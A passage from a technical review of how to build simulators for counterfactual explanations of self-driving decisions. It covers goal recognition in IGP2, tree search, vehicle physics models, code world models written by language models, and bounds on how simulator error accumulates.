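It can also mislead when the true policy is not on the list, because Bayes' rule compares the types only with each other. Suppose one type gave each of vehicle 1's last three actions a probability of 0.01, and the other gave each of them 0.001. The first type now has a probability of 0.999, although it predicted none of the three actions. One remedy is to test the leading type on its own by checking how often it would produce actions this improbable. Albrecht and Stone describe such tests, and note that a failed test doesn't show why the model is wrong or how to revise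 it. A slightly wrong list may do little harm. In a pursuit game on a grid, a planning agent could do well with types that merely resembled the real ones.

### Reasoning about what others expect

Suppose two cars reach a merge at the same moment. For each driver, going first is worth 1 and waiting while the other goes is worth 0. If both wait, each gets −1, and if both go, each gets −10.

To predict vehicle 1's action by recursive reasoning, the simulator computes the best action for its driver given what she expects vehicle 0 to do. Her expectation depends on what she thinks the driver of vehicle 0 expects her to do. The recursion stops at a fixed depth, where the simulator uses assumed probabilities, such as an even chance of each action.

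At depth 1, the driver of vehicle 1 expects vehicle 0 to go half the time. Going is then worth $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 10 = -4.5$ on average, and waiting is worth −0.5, so she waits. At depth 2, she expects the other driver to reason this way and wait, so she goes. At depth 3, she waits again. The prediction therefore depends on a depth that nobody can observe. Albrecht and Stone cite a model that Camerer and colleagues fitted to a large collection of human play, in which people reasoned to an average depth of 1.5. A particular driver may reason to a different depth, so it would be safer to draw a depth for each rollout, as one draws a type.

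If only the rewards are known, a natural default is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. But the merge has three: vehicle 0 goes and vehicle 1 waits, or the other way round, or each goes at random with probability 1/6. In the third, both vehicles wait 69 per cent of the time and both go about 3 per cent. The rewards don't determine which equilibrium the drivers will follow, though a priority sign might.

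An equilibrium is more useful as a first guess. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker method that starts with an equilibrium model of the opponent and gradually shifts it towards the opponent's observed play.

Suppose a `whatif` query intervenes to make vehicle 0 go. If we solve the game again with that action fixed, vehicle 1 always waits, as if its driver had known about the override in advance. Some learned models have the same leakage. If we instead keep vehicle 1's policy from the third equilibrium, it still goes one time in six, even if its driver can see vehicle 0 accelerating. The game therefore needs several steps, so that vehicle 1 starts with its old policy and responds once its driver can see vehicle 0 move.

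Solving the game again after a `remove` query is reasonable, since every driver can see that the road is empty. However, almost all methods in the survey assume that the number of agents stays constant. The `add` and `remove` queries therefore need models that still work when a vehicle appears or disappears.

### Goal recognition in IGP2

CEMA's experiments use the planner IGP2, which predicts the other vehicles' behaviour by goal recognition. In *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020) assume that each vehicle is heading for one of a few possible goals and gets there using manoeuvres from a known list. For each goal, IGP2 calculates how much worse the observed driving is than the best way of reaching that goal.

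Take vehicle 1 from the driving scene, which has moved into the right lane and is slowing down before the junction.

1. The program lists the possible goals, which are normally the visible ends of the vehicle's road and of the roads that connect to it. Here they are turning right and going straight on. Both have the same prior probability.
2. For each goal, it searches for the best plan from the place where it first observed vehicle 1. Let $\hat{r}$ be the reward of this plan.
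3. It searches again from where vehicle 1 is now, and joins the resulting plan to the driving it has already observed. Let $\bar{r}$ be the reward of this combined drive, which is the best one that includes what vehicle 1 really did.
4. It turns the difference into a likelihood, $L = \exp(\beta(\bar{r} - \hat{r}))$, with $\beta = 1$.
5. It multiplies each likelihood by the prior and rescales, as Bayes' rule requires.
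6. For each goal it keeps up to two plans, and gives each a probability proportional to $\exp(\gamma r)$, where $r$ is the plan's reward and $\gamma = 1$.

The searches use the A\* algorithm, which builds plans one macro action at a time. It always extends the plan with the lowest estimated total driving time, which is the time used so far plus the time needed to drive in a straight line to the goal at the speed limit. Since the estimate of the remaining time is never too high, the search finds the fastest plan. The program then smooths the speeds so that a real car could follow them and computes a reward from driving time, jerk, the curvature of the path and the distance to the car ahead.

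Moving right and slowing down is nearly the best way to turn right, so the gap between $\hat{r}$ and $\bar{r}$ for that goal is small, say 0.2. A driver going straight on would have done better by staying in her lane and keeping her speed, so the gap for that goal might be 2.0.

| Goal | Reward gap | Likelihood | Probability | After CEMA's smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.819 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
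| Straight on | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

If the rewards of the two plans for turning right differ by 0.5, the plans get probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Before smoothing, a rollout therefore uses the better one with probability $0.86 \times 0.62 \approx 0.53$.

The likelihood uses the gap between the two rewards because the reward alone would make nearby goals seem more likely. A distant goal takes longer to reach however well one drives, but this extra time lowers both rewards, so it cancels out in the gap.

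The value $\beta = 1$ has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the gaps 2 and 20, and raise the odds in favour of turning right from 6 to 1 to about 66 million to 1. With recorded traffic, we could adjust $\beta$ until the probabilities matched what drivers did, but without it we have to guess the value.

Albrecht and colleagues tested the method in four traffic scenes, with 100 random variations of each. In every variation, the probability of the true goal rose as the program observed more. In two scenes they also deleted the whole lane change from the observations and used A\* to fill the gap, and the program still recognised the goal. But the simulated drivers picked their manoeuvres from the same list that the program planned with, so human drivers would be a harder test.

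### What happens to the goals after an intervention

Goal recognition suits what-if questions because a vehicle's goal can stay the same when the scene changes. If vehicle 0 blocks the lane that vehicle 1 would have used, vehicle 1 can still head for the right turn by another plan, but the simulator has to search for that plan. In its own planning, IGP2 samples a path for each of the other vehicles at the start of the simulation. Each vehicle follows its path and automatically keeps its distance, so it can brake for vehicle 0 but won't change lanes because of it.

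Overriding a vehicle requires two separate inferences about its goal. When AXIS forces vehicle 1 to brake, the braking is no evidence of where vehicle 1 is going. But vehicle 0's planner has no information about the override, so it should infer from the braking that vehicle 1 is probably turning right, as the real planner would, and perhaps change lanes in response. If both inferences used the same probabilities, either vehicle 1 would actually turn because AXIS made it brake, or vehicle 0 would fail to respond to braking that it would normally respond to.

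### What smoothing buys and what it costs

CEMA smooths IGP2's probabilities by adding $\alpha = 0.1$ to each and rescaling them. This matters most for options to which IGP2 assigns very low probabilities. If going straight on had a probability of 0.001, a hundred rollouts would have about a 10 per cent chance of including it at least once. Smoothing raises the probability to 0.084, so about eight of the hundred rollouts would include it.

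Smoothing reduces realism more when there are more vehicles. Suppose that, for each vehicle, IGP2 considers two goals and assigns almost all the probability to one of them. After smoothing, each vehicle pursues the other goal one time in twelve. With five other vehicles, at least one pursues its unlikely goal in 35 per cent of rollouts. With 19 others, as in the largest scene used to test CEMA, the figure would be 81 per cent.

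The same $\alpha$ also has a stronger effect on a longer list. Smoothing is equivalent to mixing the planner's probabilities with equal ones, where the equal ones have a share of $d\alpha/(1 + d\alpha)$ for $d$ options. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that share is a sixth for two options and a half for ten, so anyone who adds goals to the list should lower $\alpha$.

Smoothing also treats a slightly odd manoeuvre and an absurd one almost alike. One could lower $\beta$ instead. With $\beta = 0.5$, the goals in the example get probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29, while a goal with a reward gap of 50 remains practically impossible. This is more realistic, but it doesn't guarantee coverage, and the program would need more evidence before it assigned a high probability to any one goal.

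### A driver who makes a mistake

IGP2's likelihood allows for imperfect driving, since a gap of 1 makes the observed behaviour less likely but not impossible. Many mistakes don't affect the result. If a swerve by vehicle 1 adds 1.0 to the gap whichever way the vehicle is going, both likelihoods shrink by the same factor and the probabilities don't change.

A mistake misleads the program when it looks like good driving towards another goal. A driver who is going straight on but slows down to look at her phone behaves much like one who is about to turn right. Albrecht and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a vehicle slowed down as if to leave a roundabout, or to let the ego merge, and then suddenly accelerated and went straight on. A version of IGP2 that planned only for the most probable goal and path had collisions in 2 to 3 per cent of runs. The full version, which also planned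 for the less probable ones, had none. A simulator should likewise sample from all the goals instead of assuming the most likely one.

But drawing a different goal doesn't reproduce the mistake itself, because every plan that IGP2 predicts is competent. Suppose vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's distracted driver braked for no reason. If CEMA restarts before the braking, vehicle 1 may brake in some rollouts because it is turning, but never because its driver is distracted. CEMA could then give the turn as the cause of the lane change. AXIS might do better, because a `whatif` query can force the vehicle to stop regardless of its goal. Two of the ten scenes that Gyevnár and colleagues used to test AXIS contain a driver who behaves irrationally.

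Several methods relax the assumption of rationality. Nielsen and Jensen, as described by Albrecht and Stone, infer preferences while allowing random departures from the best choice. This accounts for slips but not for habits, such as always braking too late. A list of types could include a late braker or a distracted driver, but only if the modeller thinks of them. If recordings from a junction become available, decision trees can replace inverse planning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues, 2022) describes GRIT, which learns such trees from recorded driving. GRIT was about as accurate as deep learning on two datasets, and a person can read its trees. Because it learns from what people did, it can use common mistakes as evidence for the driver's true goal.

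### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose the driver of vehicle 1 is pulling over to drop off a passenger, but the list of goals contains only turning right and going straight on. The gaps might be 6 and 8, respectively. Bayes' rule then gives turning right a probability of 0.88, even though the driving fits neither goal. The poor fit can be detected from the smallest gap, because a gap of 6 means a likelihood of about 0.0025. A simulator could flag any vehicle whose smallest gap is this large.

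IGP2 handles one such case by adding goals during the episode. When a vehicle stops, the program can add stopping at that place as a possible goal. In one of the test scenes, this correctly identified a driver who was leaving room for the ego vehicle to merge. But a goal invented to match what a vehicle has just done will always fit well. A driver who stalls her engine would also seem to have wanted to stop there. Added goals should therefore start with a low prior, or the program will always rate them the most probable.

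Given a text description of the scene, a language model could propose goals that no fixed rule would generate. If the description mentions a school and a car with its hazard lights on, the model might suggest that the driver is collecting a child, and inverse planning could then test that idea against the observed driving. The priors would again need care. If the language model adds eight reasons for stopping to a list of two destinations, and all ten get equal priors, stopping has a prior probability of 0.8. It would be better to set a prior for stopping as a whole and divide it among the reasons.

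Sometimes the driver's true goal is among the candidates, but the driver is reacting to an object that the ego can't see. GOFI, an extension of IGP2 that Ahmed and colleagues summarise, infers goals and hidden objects together. It raises the probability of a hidden object when a driver's behaviour would be irrational on an empty road but sensible if something were behind a building.

Suppose a car going straight on stops although it has priority. With nothing hidden, the reward gap is 3, and with a hidden car it is 0.1. The prior probability of a hidden car is 0.1. Using IGP2's likelihood, the probability of a hidden car becomes

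$$\frac{0.1 \times e^{-0.1}}{0.1 \times e^{-0.1} + 0.9 \times e^{-3}} \approx 0.67$$

The rollouts should then include a hidden car about two times in three. In simulated driving, GOFI reduced the number of collisions. But it still assumes that the observed car is behaving rationally, and looks for something that would make its behaviour rational. If the observed car has in fact broken down, GOFI will put a nonexistent vehicle behind the building. To avoid this, the list of explanations has to include breakdowns.

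### A driver who changes her mind

IGP2 evaluates the whole observed drive against each goal, so early evidence still counts after it is out of date. Suppose the driver of vehicle 1 first heads straight on, in the wrong lane for a right turn, and then decides to turn right. By the time she has moved over and slowed down, the gap might be 3 for turning right, because of the early detour, and 2 for going straight on. The probability of turning right is then only 0.27, although her recent driving clearly suggests a right turn. If IGP2 used only her driving since she changed her mind, the gaps might be 0 and 2, and the probability would be 0.88.

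The program has to infer when a driver's behaviour changed. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that give recent observations more weight or allow for an agent occasionally switching policies. Both help the program detect a real change sooner, but also make it more likely to misclassify a driver's hesitation as one. Albrecht and Stone regard modelling changing behaviour as an open problem, especially in plan recognition.

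In explanations, the intervention itself may also change another agent's goal. If a `whatif` query keeps vehicle 0 beside vehicle 1 until the junction, vehicle 1 may be unable to get into the lane for its turn. Many real drivers would give up and take the next turning, but a simulator that holds the goal fixed might make vehicle 1 stop in the road and wait for a gap. AXIS would then report a long delay for everyone behind.

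## Generating alternative futures by planning

Goal recognition infers each vehicle's likely destination, but a rollout also needs every movement on the way there. When there are no recordings, a search program can generate these movements by simulating a driver's options with equations for how a car moves and picking the best. IGP2, the planner in the CEMA and AXIS experiments, works this way.

### Equations for the car and the gap ahead

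Albrecht and colleagues move their simulated vehicles with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one steerable front wheel and one rear wheel. In a common version, the rear wheel is at $(x, y)$, the car points in direction $\psi$ and travels at speed $v$, and the driver chooses an acceleration $a$ and a steering angle $\delta$. Over a short time $\Delta t$, the state changes as follows:

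$$x \leftarrow x + v\cos\psi\,\Delta t, \qquad y \leftarrow y + v\sin\psi\,\Delta t$$

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta\,\Delta t, \qquad v \leftarrow v + a\,\Delta t$$

The first line moves the car in the direction it is pointing. In the second, $L$ is the distance between the axles, so a longer car turns more slowly. With $L = 2.7$ metres, a speed of 10 metres per second and a steering angle of 2 degrees, the car turns by about 7.4 degrees per second.

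At that steering angle, the car follows a circle with a radius of about 77 metres, whatever its speed. At 20 m/s, this requires a sideways acceleration of 5.2 m/s². If a wet road allows only about 4 m/s², a real car would slide wide, but the simulated car stays on the circle because the model doesn't account for limited tyre grip. Someone explaining a drive on a slippery road would have to add a limit on acceleration in every direction.

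The vehicles keep their distance with the intelligent driver model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration to

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max} b}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, $s$ is the gap to the car ahead, and $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants. $s^*$ is the sum of a minimum gap $s_0$, the distance covered in a reaction time $T$, and an extra amount that grows with $\Delta v$, the speed at which the car is closing in. The constant $b$ is a comfortable rate of braking.

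Suppose vehicle 0 drives at 15 m/s, 30 metres behind vehicle 1, which has slowed to 10 m/s. With $v_0 = 20$, $a_{\max} = 1.5$, $b = 2$, $s_0 = 2$ and $T = 1.5$, the desired gap is about 46 metres, and vehicle 0 brakes at 2.5 m/s². If a `remove` query deletes vehicle 1, the last term in the bracket disappears and vehicle 0 accelerates at 1.0 m/s². An expert can choose plausible values for these constants without a dataset, because each has a physical meaning.

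Macro actions connect these equations to decisions. Each one supplies a path and target speeds, and a controller sets steering and acceleration in proportion to the car's deviation from them. Some also include waiting. "Change left" follows the current lane until the left lane is clear, and "exit" gives way to other traffic before turning. A search over macro actions can therefore look many seconds ahead in a few steps.

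### How IGP2 searches

IGP2 chooses the ego's next macro action using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many futures and mostly tries the options that have done well so far.

1. For every other vehicle, the program draws a current manoeuvre, a goal and a trajectory, using the probabilities from goal recognition.
2. It lists the macro actions that the ego could start now, and chooses one by a rule called UCB1.
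3. It moves all the vehicles until that macro action ends.
4. If the ego has crashed, the simulation ends with a reward of −1. If the ego has reached its goal, the simulation ends with the reward for the whole drive. Otherwise the program goes back to step 2, up to a limit of five macro actions, after which the reward is also −1.
5. It passes the reward back to the macro actions that led to it.

In the published experiments, the program ran 30 such simulations every second and then carried out the macro action with the highest estimated value. It needed to look several steps ahead, because a version that planned only one macro action ahead often took a wrong turn and so completed none of the routes through two simulated towns.

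UCB1 balances trying what has worked against trying what is still uncertain. It chooses the macro action with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the macro action's estimated value, $n$ is how often the search has tried it from this state, and $N$ is how often the search has tried anything from this state. The default for $c$ in the documentation of IGP2 is $\sqrt{2}$.

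Suppose staying in the lane has a mean reward of 0.5 after 10 tries, and changing lanes has 0.4 after 2. With $N = 12$, staying scores $0.5 + \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\ln 12/10} \approx 1.20$ and changing scores $0.4 + \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\ln 12/2} \approx 1.98$. The search tries the lane change next, because two tries are weak evidence that it is worse. If its mean stayed at 0.4, the search would try it six times in a row before going back to staying in the lane.

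This depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards were ten times larger, the means would be 5 and 4, the scores would be about 5.70 and 5.58, and the search would choose to stay. Aguilar Martín (2026) notes in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* that the value $\sqrt{2}$ was derived for rewards between 0 and 1. He used it with game scores from −1 to 1 and found that doubling it did not change the results of his test games. Anyone who writes a new reward for traffic should make the same check.

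To pass a reward back, the program updates the value of each macro action in the simulated plan:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{1}{n}\,(\text{target} - Q)$$

For the last macro action, the target is the reward itself. For an earlier one, it is the value of the best macro action that could follow. For example, "continue" might have a value of 0.3 when the search chooses it for the fourth time. If the best follow-up is worth 0.7, the value of "continue" rises to $0.3 + (0.7 - 0.3)/4 = 0.4$. Its value is thus based on the best plan that begins with it, and poor follow-ups that the search tried don't count against it. The drawback is that a follow-up that did well by luck counts in full.

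Thirty simulations are few enough that chance can affect the result of the search. If vehicle 1 brakes sharply in 5 per cent of its possible futures, and the search tries a macro action eight times, there is a 66 per cent chance that none of those simulations includes the braking. IGP2's documentation gives a default of only five simulations for a driving agent. Two searches from the same state may therefore choose different macro actions, so an explanation needs repeated runs even when nothing else in the scene is random.

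### The other cars inside the search

During the ego's search, the other vehicles can brake for the ego but keep the goals and routes sampled at the start of each simulation. The A\* search that plans these routes assumes every other vehicle stays in its lane at a constant speed, and it doesn't check for collisions.

Suppose vehicle 0 tries to merge into dense traffic by edging towards a gap until the driver behind the gap gives way. Before vehicle 0 moves, IGP2's search sets whether that driver intends to leave room. Edging forward can make her brake but can't change her intention, so IGP2 can't find plans that depend on changing what another driver intends.

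If the real car runs IGP2, the simulated ego should have this limitation too, because a better planner would make choices the real car would not. The simulated drivers outside the ego's search should still react as realistically as possible.

A replacement planner may mislead even when it makes the same choice as the real one. When Albrecht and colleagues replaced goal recognition with the assumption that other vehicles keep their speed, the ego vehicle still changed lanes in their version of the lane-change scene, but later. It moved left because vehicle 1 was already slow, whereas IGP2 had moved left because it inferred that vehicle 1 was about to exit.

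One can also explain a decision directly from the search, without further simulation. XAVI, the method in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022), converts the record of one search into a network of probabilities linking the other vehicles' goals, the ego's macro actions and the components of the reward. In the lane-change scene, XAVI's explanation is that going straight would probably have been slower, because the vehicle in front was likely to move right and exit.

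XAVI reuses the planner's own calculations and adds almost no computation. But it estimates the probability of each macro action from how often the search tried it, and UCB1 tries some actions only because their value estimates are uncertain. If an action was tried only twice, the estimate of what would have followed is also poor. Because the other vehicles' trajectories are fixed within each simulation, the record can't be used to work out how another driver would have changed route in response to the ego vehicle.

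### Do vehicles replan during a counterfactual run?

AXIS runs its queries in a simulator where every vehicle follows either A\* or Monte Carlo tree search. Gyevnár and colleagues don't specify which vehicles use which, or whether they renew their plans after an intervention. The documentation of IGP2 describes these agents:

| Agent in IGP2 | When it makes a new plan |
|---|---|
| `MCTSAgent` | When its plan runs out or the planning interval has passed; it then repeats goal recognition and the search |
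| `TrafficAgent` | When someone sets its destination, for which A\* computes a list of macro actions |
| `TrajectoryAgent` | Never; it follows a given trajectory |

If AXIS uses these agents unchanged, a vehicle using tree search replans during a counterfactual run, while one using A\* keeps its route. The A\* vehicle can still wait at a junction or delay a lane change until the lane is clear, because its macro actions include those reactions.

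A `remove` query works only if the ego replans. If the ego, vehicle 0, followed its old list of macro actions, it would still change lanes after vehicle 1 was removed, as it does in a replay.

Whether the other vehicles replan affects how disruptive an intervention appears. Suppose a `whatif` query makes vehicle 0 stop in its lane with vehicle 2 behind it. If vehicle 2 keeps to its A\* route straight ahead, it may wait for as long as vehicle 0 is stopped, and AXIS would report a blocked road. If vehicle 2 replans, it can go round, and AXIS would report a brief delay.

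The program also has to save the ego's current plan and the time since its last search, so that the ego replans in the rollout when the real ego would have. If the ego plans once a second and a rollout restarts 0.4 seconds after the last search, the real ego would have followed its old plan for another 0.6 seconds, or 9 metres at 15 metres per second. The saved memory should leave out anything the ego had forgotten. IGP2's `MCTSAgent` immediately forgets any vehicle that leaves its view, so if a van briefly hides vehicle 1, the ego loses the evidence about vehicle 1's goal.

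Replanning also takes a lot of computation. A vehicle that plans every second with 30 simulations runs 300 in a ten-second rollout, and 30,000 in the hundred rollouts that CEMA uses for one kind of explanation. With five such vehicles, the total is 150,000. If the other vehicles ran their own searches inside the ego's search, the total would multiply again.

### Other ways to plan

The right search method depends on what the simulated driver knows and on how much she has to think about other people's reactions.

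| Method | What it assumes | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| A\* | One agent plans, and everything else is predictable | Long plans with many options |
| POMCP | Starting probabilities for hidden facts, and a simulator to sample from | Observations that few samples match |
| Joint or game-theoretic planning | Everyone's rewards, and how far they anticipate each other | The number of combined actions |
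| Search guided by a learned policy | Some recorded or simulated driving | Training, and running a network during the search |

A\* is enough for background traffic. With five macro actions, there are at most 625 sequences of four, and A\* usually examines only some of them. It suits a driver on a quiet road, but not a driver whose best choice depends on whether someone else gives way.

POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which Silver and Veness published in 2010, plans for agents that can't see everything by keeping a large set of guesses about the hidden state. Suppose a car is behind a building in 100 of 1,000 guesses, and a visible driver would stop with probability 0.8 if the car is there and 0.1 if it isn't. If she stops, about 80 guesses with a hidden car and 90 without one remain consistent with what she did, so the probability of a hidden car rises from 10 to 47 per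 cent. Planning continues from the remaining guesses. If a very unusual event leaves none, the program needs a way to generate new ones.

POMCP also lets a plan depend on what the agent will observe along the way. IGP2's code identifies each point in its search by the macro actions that led there, not by what the ego has observed. Suppose vehicle 1 is equally likely to turn or go straight on, and the ego will be able to tell which in a second. If vehicle 1 turns, changing lanes is worth 0.8 and staying is worth 0.2. If it goes straight on, they are worth 0.4 and 0.9. IGP2's search averages over the two cases, so it values waiting at 0.6, the average for changing lanes afterwards. A search that can choose after observing vehicle 1 would value waiting at $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.85$. If changing lanes at once is worth 0.7, IGP2 changes lanes and POMCP waits. When IGP2 itself drives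 the ego, the simulation should reproduce this early lane change, but IGP2 may be a poor model of a patient human driver.

In joint planning, the program chooses actions for several vehicles together. This suits two drivers at a merge who each watch what the other does, and it can represent a driver edging forward to make another give way. But four vehicles with five macro actions each have 625 combinations of actions at every step, and about 150 billion sequences over four steps. Treating all the drivers as one team simplifies the problem but makes them too polite. If each driver has separate rewards, the result may depend on which equilibrium the program picks.

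When a little data exists, a network can learn which actions drivers usually take and direct the search towards them. A common rule replaces UCB1's score with

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n}$$

where $P$ is the learned probability of the action. In the earlier example, suppose the network gives staying in the lane a probability of 0.9 and changing lanes 0.1. With $c = \sqrt{2}$, staying now scores about 0.90 and changing 0.56, so the search tries staying. This saves effort when the network is right. It also makes the search neglect actions that were rare in the data, and explanations often depend on those.

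### Simulators written by language models

For an environment with written rules, a language model can write the transition function as code. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten two-player games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They invented four of the games so that the model could not have seen them in training. For each game, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and five recorded matches between players who moved at random. The model had to write a Python program with functions for the legal moves, the next state, each player's observations and rewards, the probabilities of chance events, and the end of the game.

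The first version of the code often contains errors, so another program turns each recorded move into a test. The code has to produce the same next state, observations, rewards and legal moves as the recording. If it fails, the language model receives the error message and writes a repair. The most reliable procedure keeps several versions of the code and chooses which one to repair next, favouring versions that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It stops when one version passes every test, or after 500 calls to the language model.

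The researchers then checked the code on 10,000 moves from new games. It was right on every move in four of the five games without hidden information, including a new variant of chess. In backgammon, the fifth, it was right on 99.93 per cent of moves. Games with hidden information also need a function that reconstructs a possible history, including other players' cards, from what one player has seen.

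| Game with hidden information | Calls to the language model | Moves predicted correctly | Histories consistent with what the player saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto (new) | 6 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of war (new) | 144 | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Gin rummy | 500 | 75% | 54% |

The paper's text gives 79 per cent of moves for gin rummy. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that gin rummy's scoring has too many steps to capture from a few games. The recordings in these tests included the hidden cards. Without them, the share of consistent histories fell to 67 per cent in bargaining and 10 per cent in gin rummy.

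Before every move, the agent ran 1,000 simulations in its generated code, using Monte Carlo tree search or, in games with hidden information, a version of it. In nine of the ten games, it beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves. Part of the agent's advantage came from playing legally. In the new chess variant, Gemini lost all 200 games, 189 of them by forfeit, for example after an illegal move.

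A harder test is to play the agent with generated code against one that runs the same search with the true rules. The paper describes the two as similarly good in the games without hidden information, but its detailed results show that the agent with generated code won only 7 or 8 backgammon games in 100. In gin rummy, it forfeited 94 per cent of its games.

Code of this kind is useful for explanation because a program can save and restore the state as ordinary data and force any legal move. Dice rolls and card draws are treated as moves by an extra player called chance, and nothing else in the code is random. Someone who has the full record can therefore get a strict counterfactual by changing one player's move and keeping the same chance moves. Removing a player is harder, because the rules of a two-player game don't define what happens with only one player.

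However, the rules of a game don't specify how people play it, so the code doesn't include a joint policy. If the original players were programs, the simulator can call them again. Otherwise it has to assume a policy, such as each player searching for the best move. Similarly, the tests check only whether a reconstructed history is possible, not how probable it is, and Lehrach and colleagues treat the other players' legal moves as equally likely when inferring hidden cards. If a poker player has raised, the simulator might give her a king and a jack equally often, although most people raise more often with a king. The simulator then has coverage, but CEMA could still rank the causes wrongly.

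Running a search before every move is slow, but a policy trained inside the generated code can choose moves without one. The policies were each trained for 10 million moves. Their only training opponent moved at random, so they may respond oddly to sensible play. In the games without hidden information, they usually lost to players that used search.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to smaller language models and also requires a function that samples complete histories consistent with one player's observations.

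### A missing rule that the tests never reach

Aguilar Martín shows how generated code can pass every test and still get important cases wrong. He added a rule to a chess game on a 5 by 5 board: if both generals survive to the hundredth move, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides about 2.5 per cent of games between random players but roughly half of games between players who use tree search, because those players survive longer.

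He then left the rule out of the description given to the language model. The probability that the rule never comes up in $N$ random games is $(1 - 0.025)^N$, or about 36 per cent for the 40 games used as tests. In 20 attempts, nine programs passed every test, and the rule never came up in the test games for any of the nine. Agents that planned with these programs won only 34.5 per cent of games against agents that used the same search with the true rules. Agents that planned with programs written from the complete description won 47.1 per cent.

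In his tests, the language model never worked out the rule from recorded games, even when given more examples of it. He concludes that these models translate rules they are given but don't infer missing ones. The evidence comes from one family of models and one main rule, but it suggests that writing a complete description is a better use of time than collecting more random games.

What-if queries have the same problem as skilled play because they deliberately create situations that random tests seldom contain. If generated traffic code omits the rule that cars must give way to ambulances, tests on thousands of ordinary junctions may not reveal the omission, but an `add` query that inserts an ambulance will immediately give a wrong answer.

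The remedy is to test the code in the situations where it will be used. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a faulty function for inferring hidden states passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. For explanations, the tests should include some scenes produced by `add`, `remove` and `whatif`, with an expert or the real system supplying the correct next states.

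### Choosing by what is available

| What is available | Where the transition function comes from | Where the joint policy comes from | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and the agents' policies | The original environment | The original policies | That a restored run repeats the original |
| Source code without the policies | The original environment | Planning, or policies trained in the environment | That the agents make the choices seen in the episode |
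| Many recordings | Known physics, or a learned model | A model learned from the recordings | That agents respond sensibly to forced actions |
| Written rules and a few recordings | Code written by a language model | Planning | That the code is right in the situations the queries create |
| Expert knowledge only | Hand-written equations | Goal recognition and search | That the goals, rewards and constants are plausible |

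A simulator can combine rows of the table. The company that runs a self-driving car has the ego's planner as code, usually has recordings of other drivers, and can write down the physics. It should always use the real planner for the ego. For the other drivers, a learned model is better in ordinary traffic because it includes habits and mistakes that a rational planner leaves out. Planning is more useful when the query creates a situation that the recordings hardly cover, such as a car stopping in a fast lane.

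When it isn't clear which applies, the company can run the query with both learned and planned drivers. If vehicle 0 keeps its lane in about 90 per cent of runs under both models when vehicle 1 is removed, the choice of model hardly matters. If it does so in 90 per cent of runs with learned drivers but 30 per cent with planned ones, the explanation depends on an assumption about the other drivers, and the company should tell the passenger what that assumption is.

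## How accurate the simulator must be, and what the experiments show

No traffic simulator is exact, so anyone who builds explanations on one needs to know how much error they can tolerate. In the mathematical worst case, tiny errors at each step add up to a useless answer. Experiments are needed to show how often real simulators come near that worst case, but the experiments on CEMA and AXIS used a simulator that closely matched the drives being explained.

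### How errors add up over a rollout

The error at a single step is the difference between the real and simulated probabilities of the next joint state. A common measure is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. If the probability that vehicle 1 brakes at the next step is 0.30 in reality and 0.31 in the simulator, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.01.

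Suppose the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, whatever has happened before. Let $E$ be an event such as "vehicle 0 changes lanes within $n$ steps", with real probability $P(E)$ and simulated probability $\hat{P}(E)$. Then

$$|P(E) - \hat{P}(E)| \le n\varepsilon$$

We can see why with a series of hybrids, where hybrid $k$ follows the simulator for the first $k$ steps and the real world after that. Hybrid 0 is the real world and hybrid $n$ is the simulator. Each hybrid differs from the next at only one step, which can change the probability of $E$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the total change over $n$ steps is at most $n\varepsilon$.

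An explanation usually compares two interventions, such as making vehicle 1 brake and making it keep its speed. The probability under each intervention may be wrong by $n\varepsilon$. If the errors are in opposite directions, the difference between the probabilities is wrong by $2n\varepsilon$.

The simulator behind CEMA and AXIS runs at 20 steps per second, so five seconds of driving is 100 steps.

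| Error per step, $\varepsilon$ | Possible error in one probability | Possible error in a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 |

The bound in the last row guarantees nothing, because no probability can be wrong by more than 1. A slightly sharper bound, $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$, gives 0.63 instead of 1, but the estimated difference between two interventions could still be wrong by 1.27. A cause that raises the probability of a lane change by 0.8 might therefore seem to lower it.

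Errors can add up in this way. Suppose the real vehicle 1 never brakes without a reason, while the simulated one does so with probability 0.001 at each step, and vehicle 0 always changes lanes in response. Vehicle 1 then brakes for no reason in $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5 per cent, of 100-step rollouts, close to the bound of 10 per cent.

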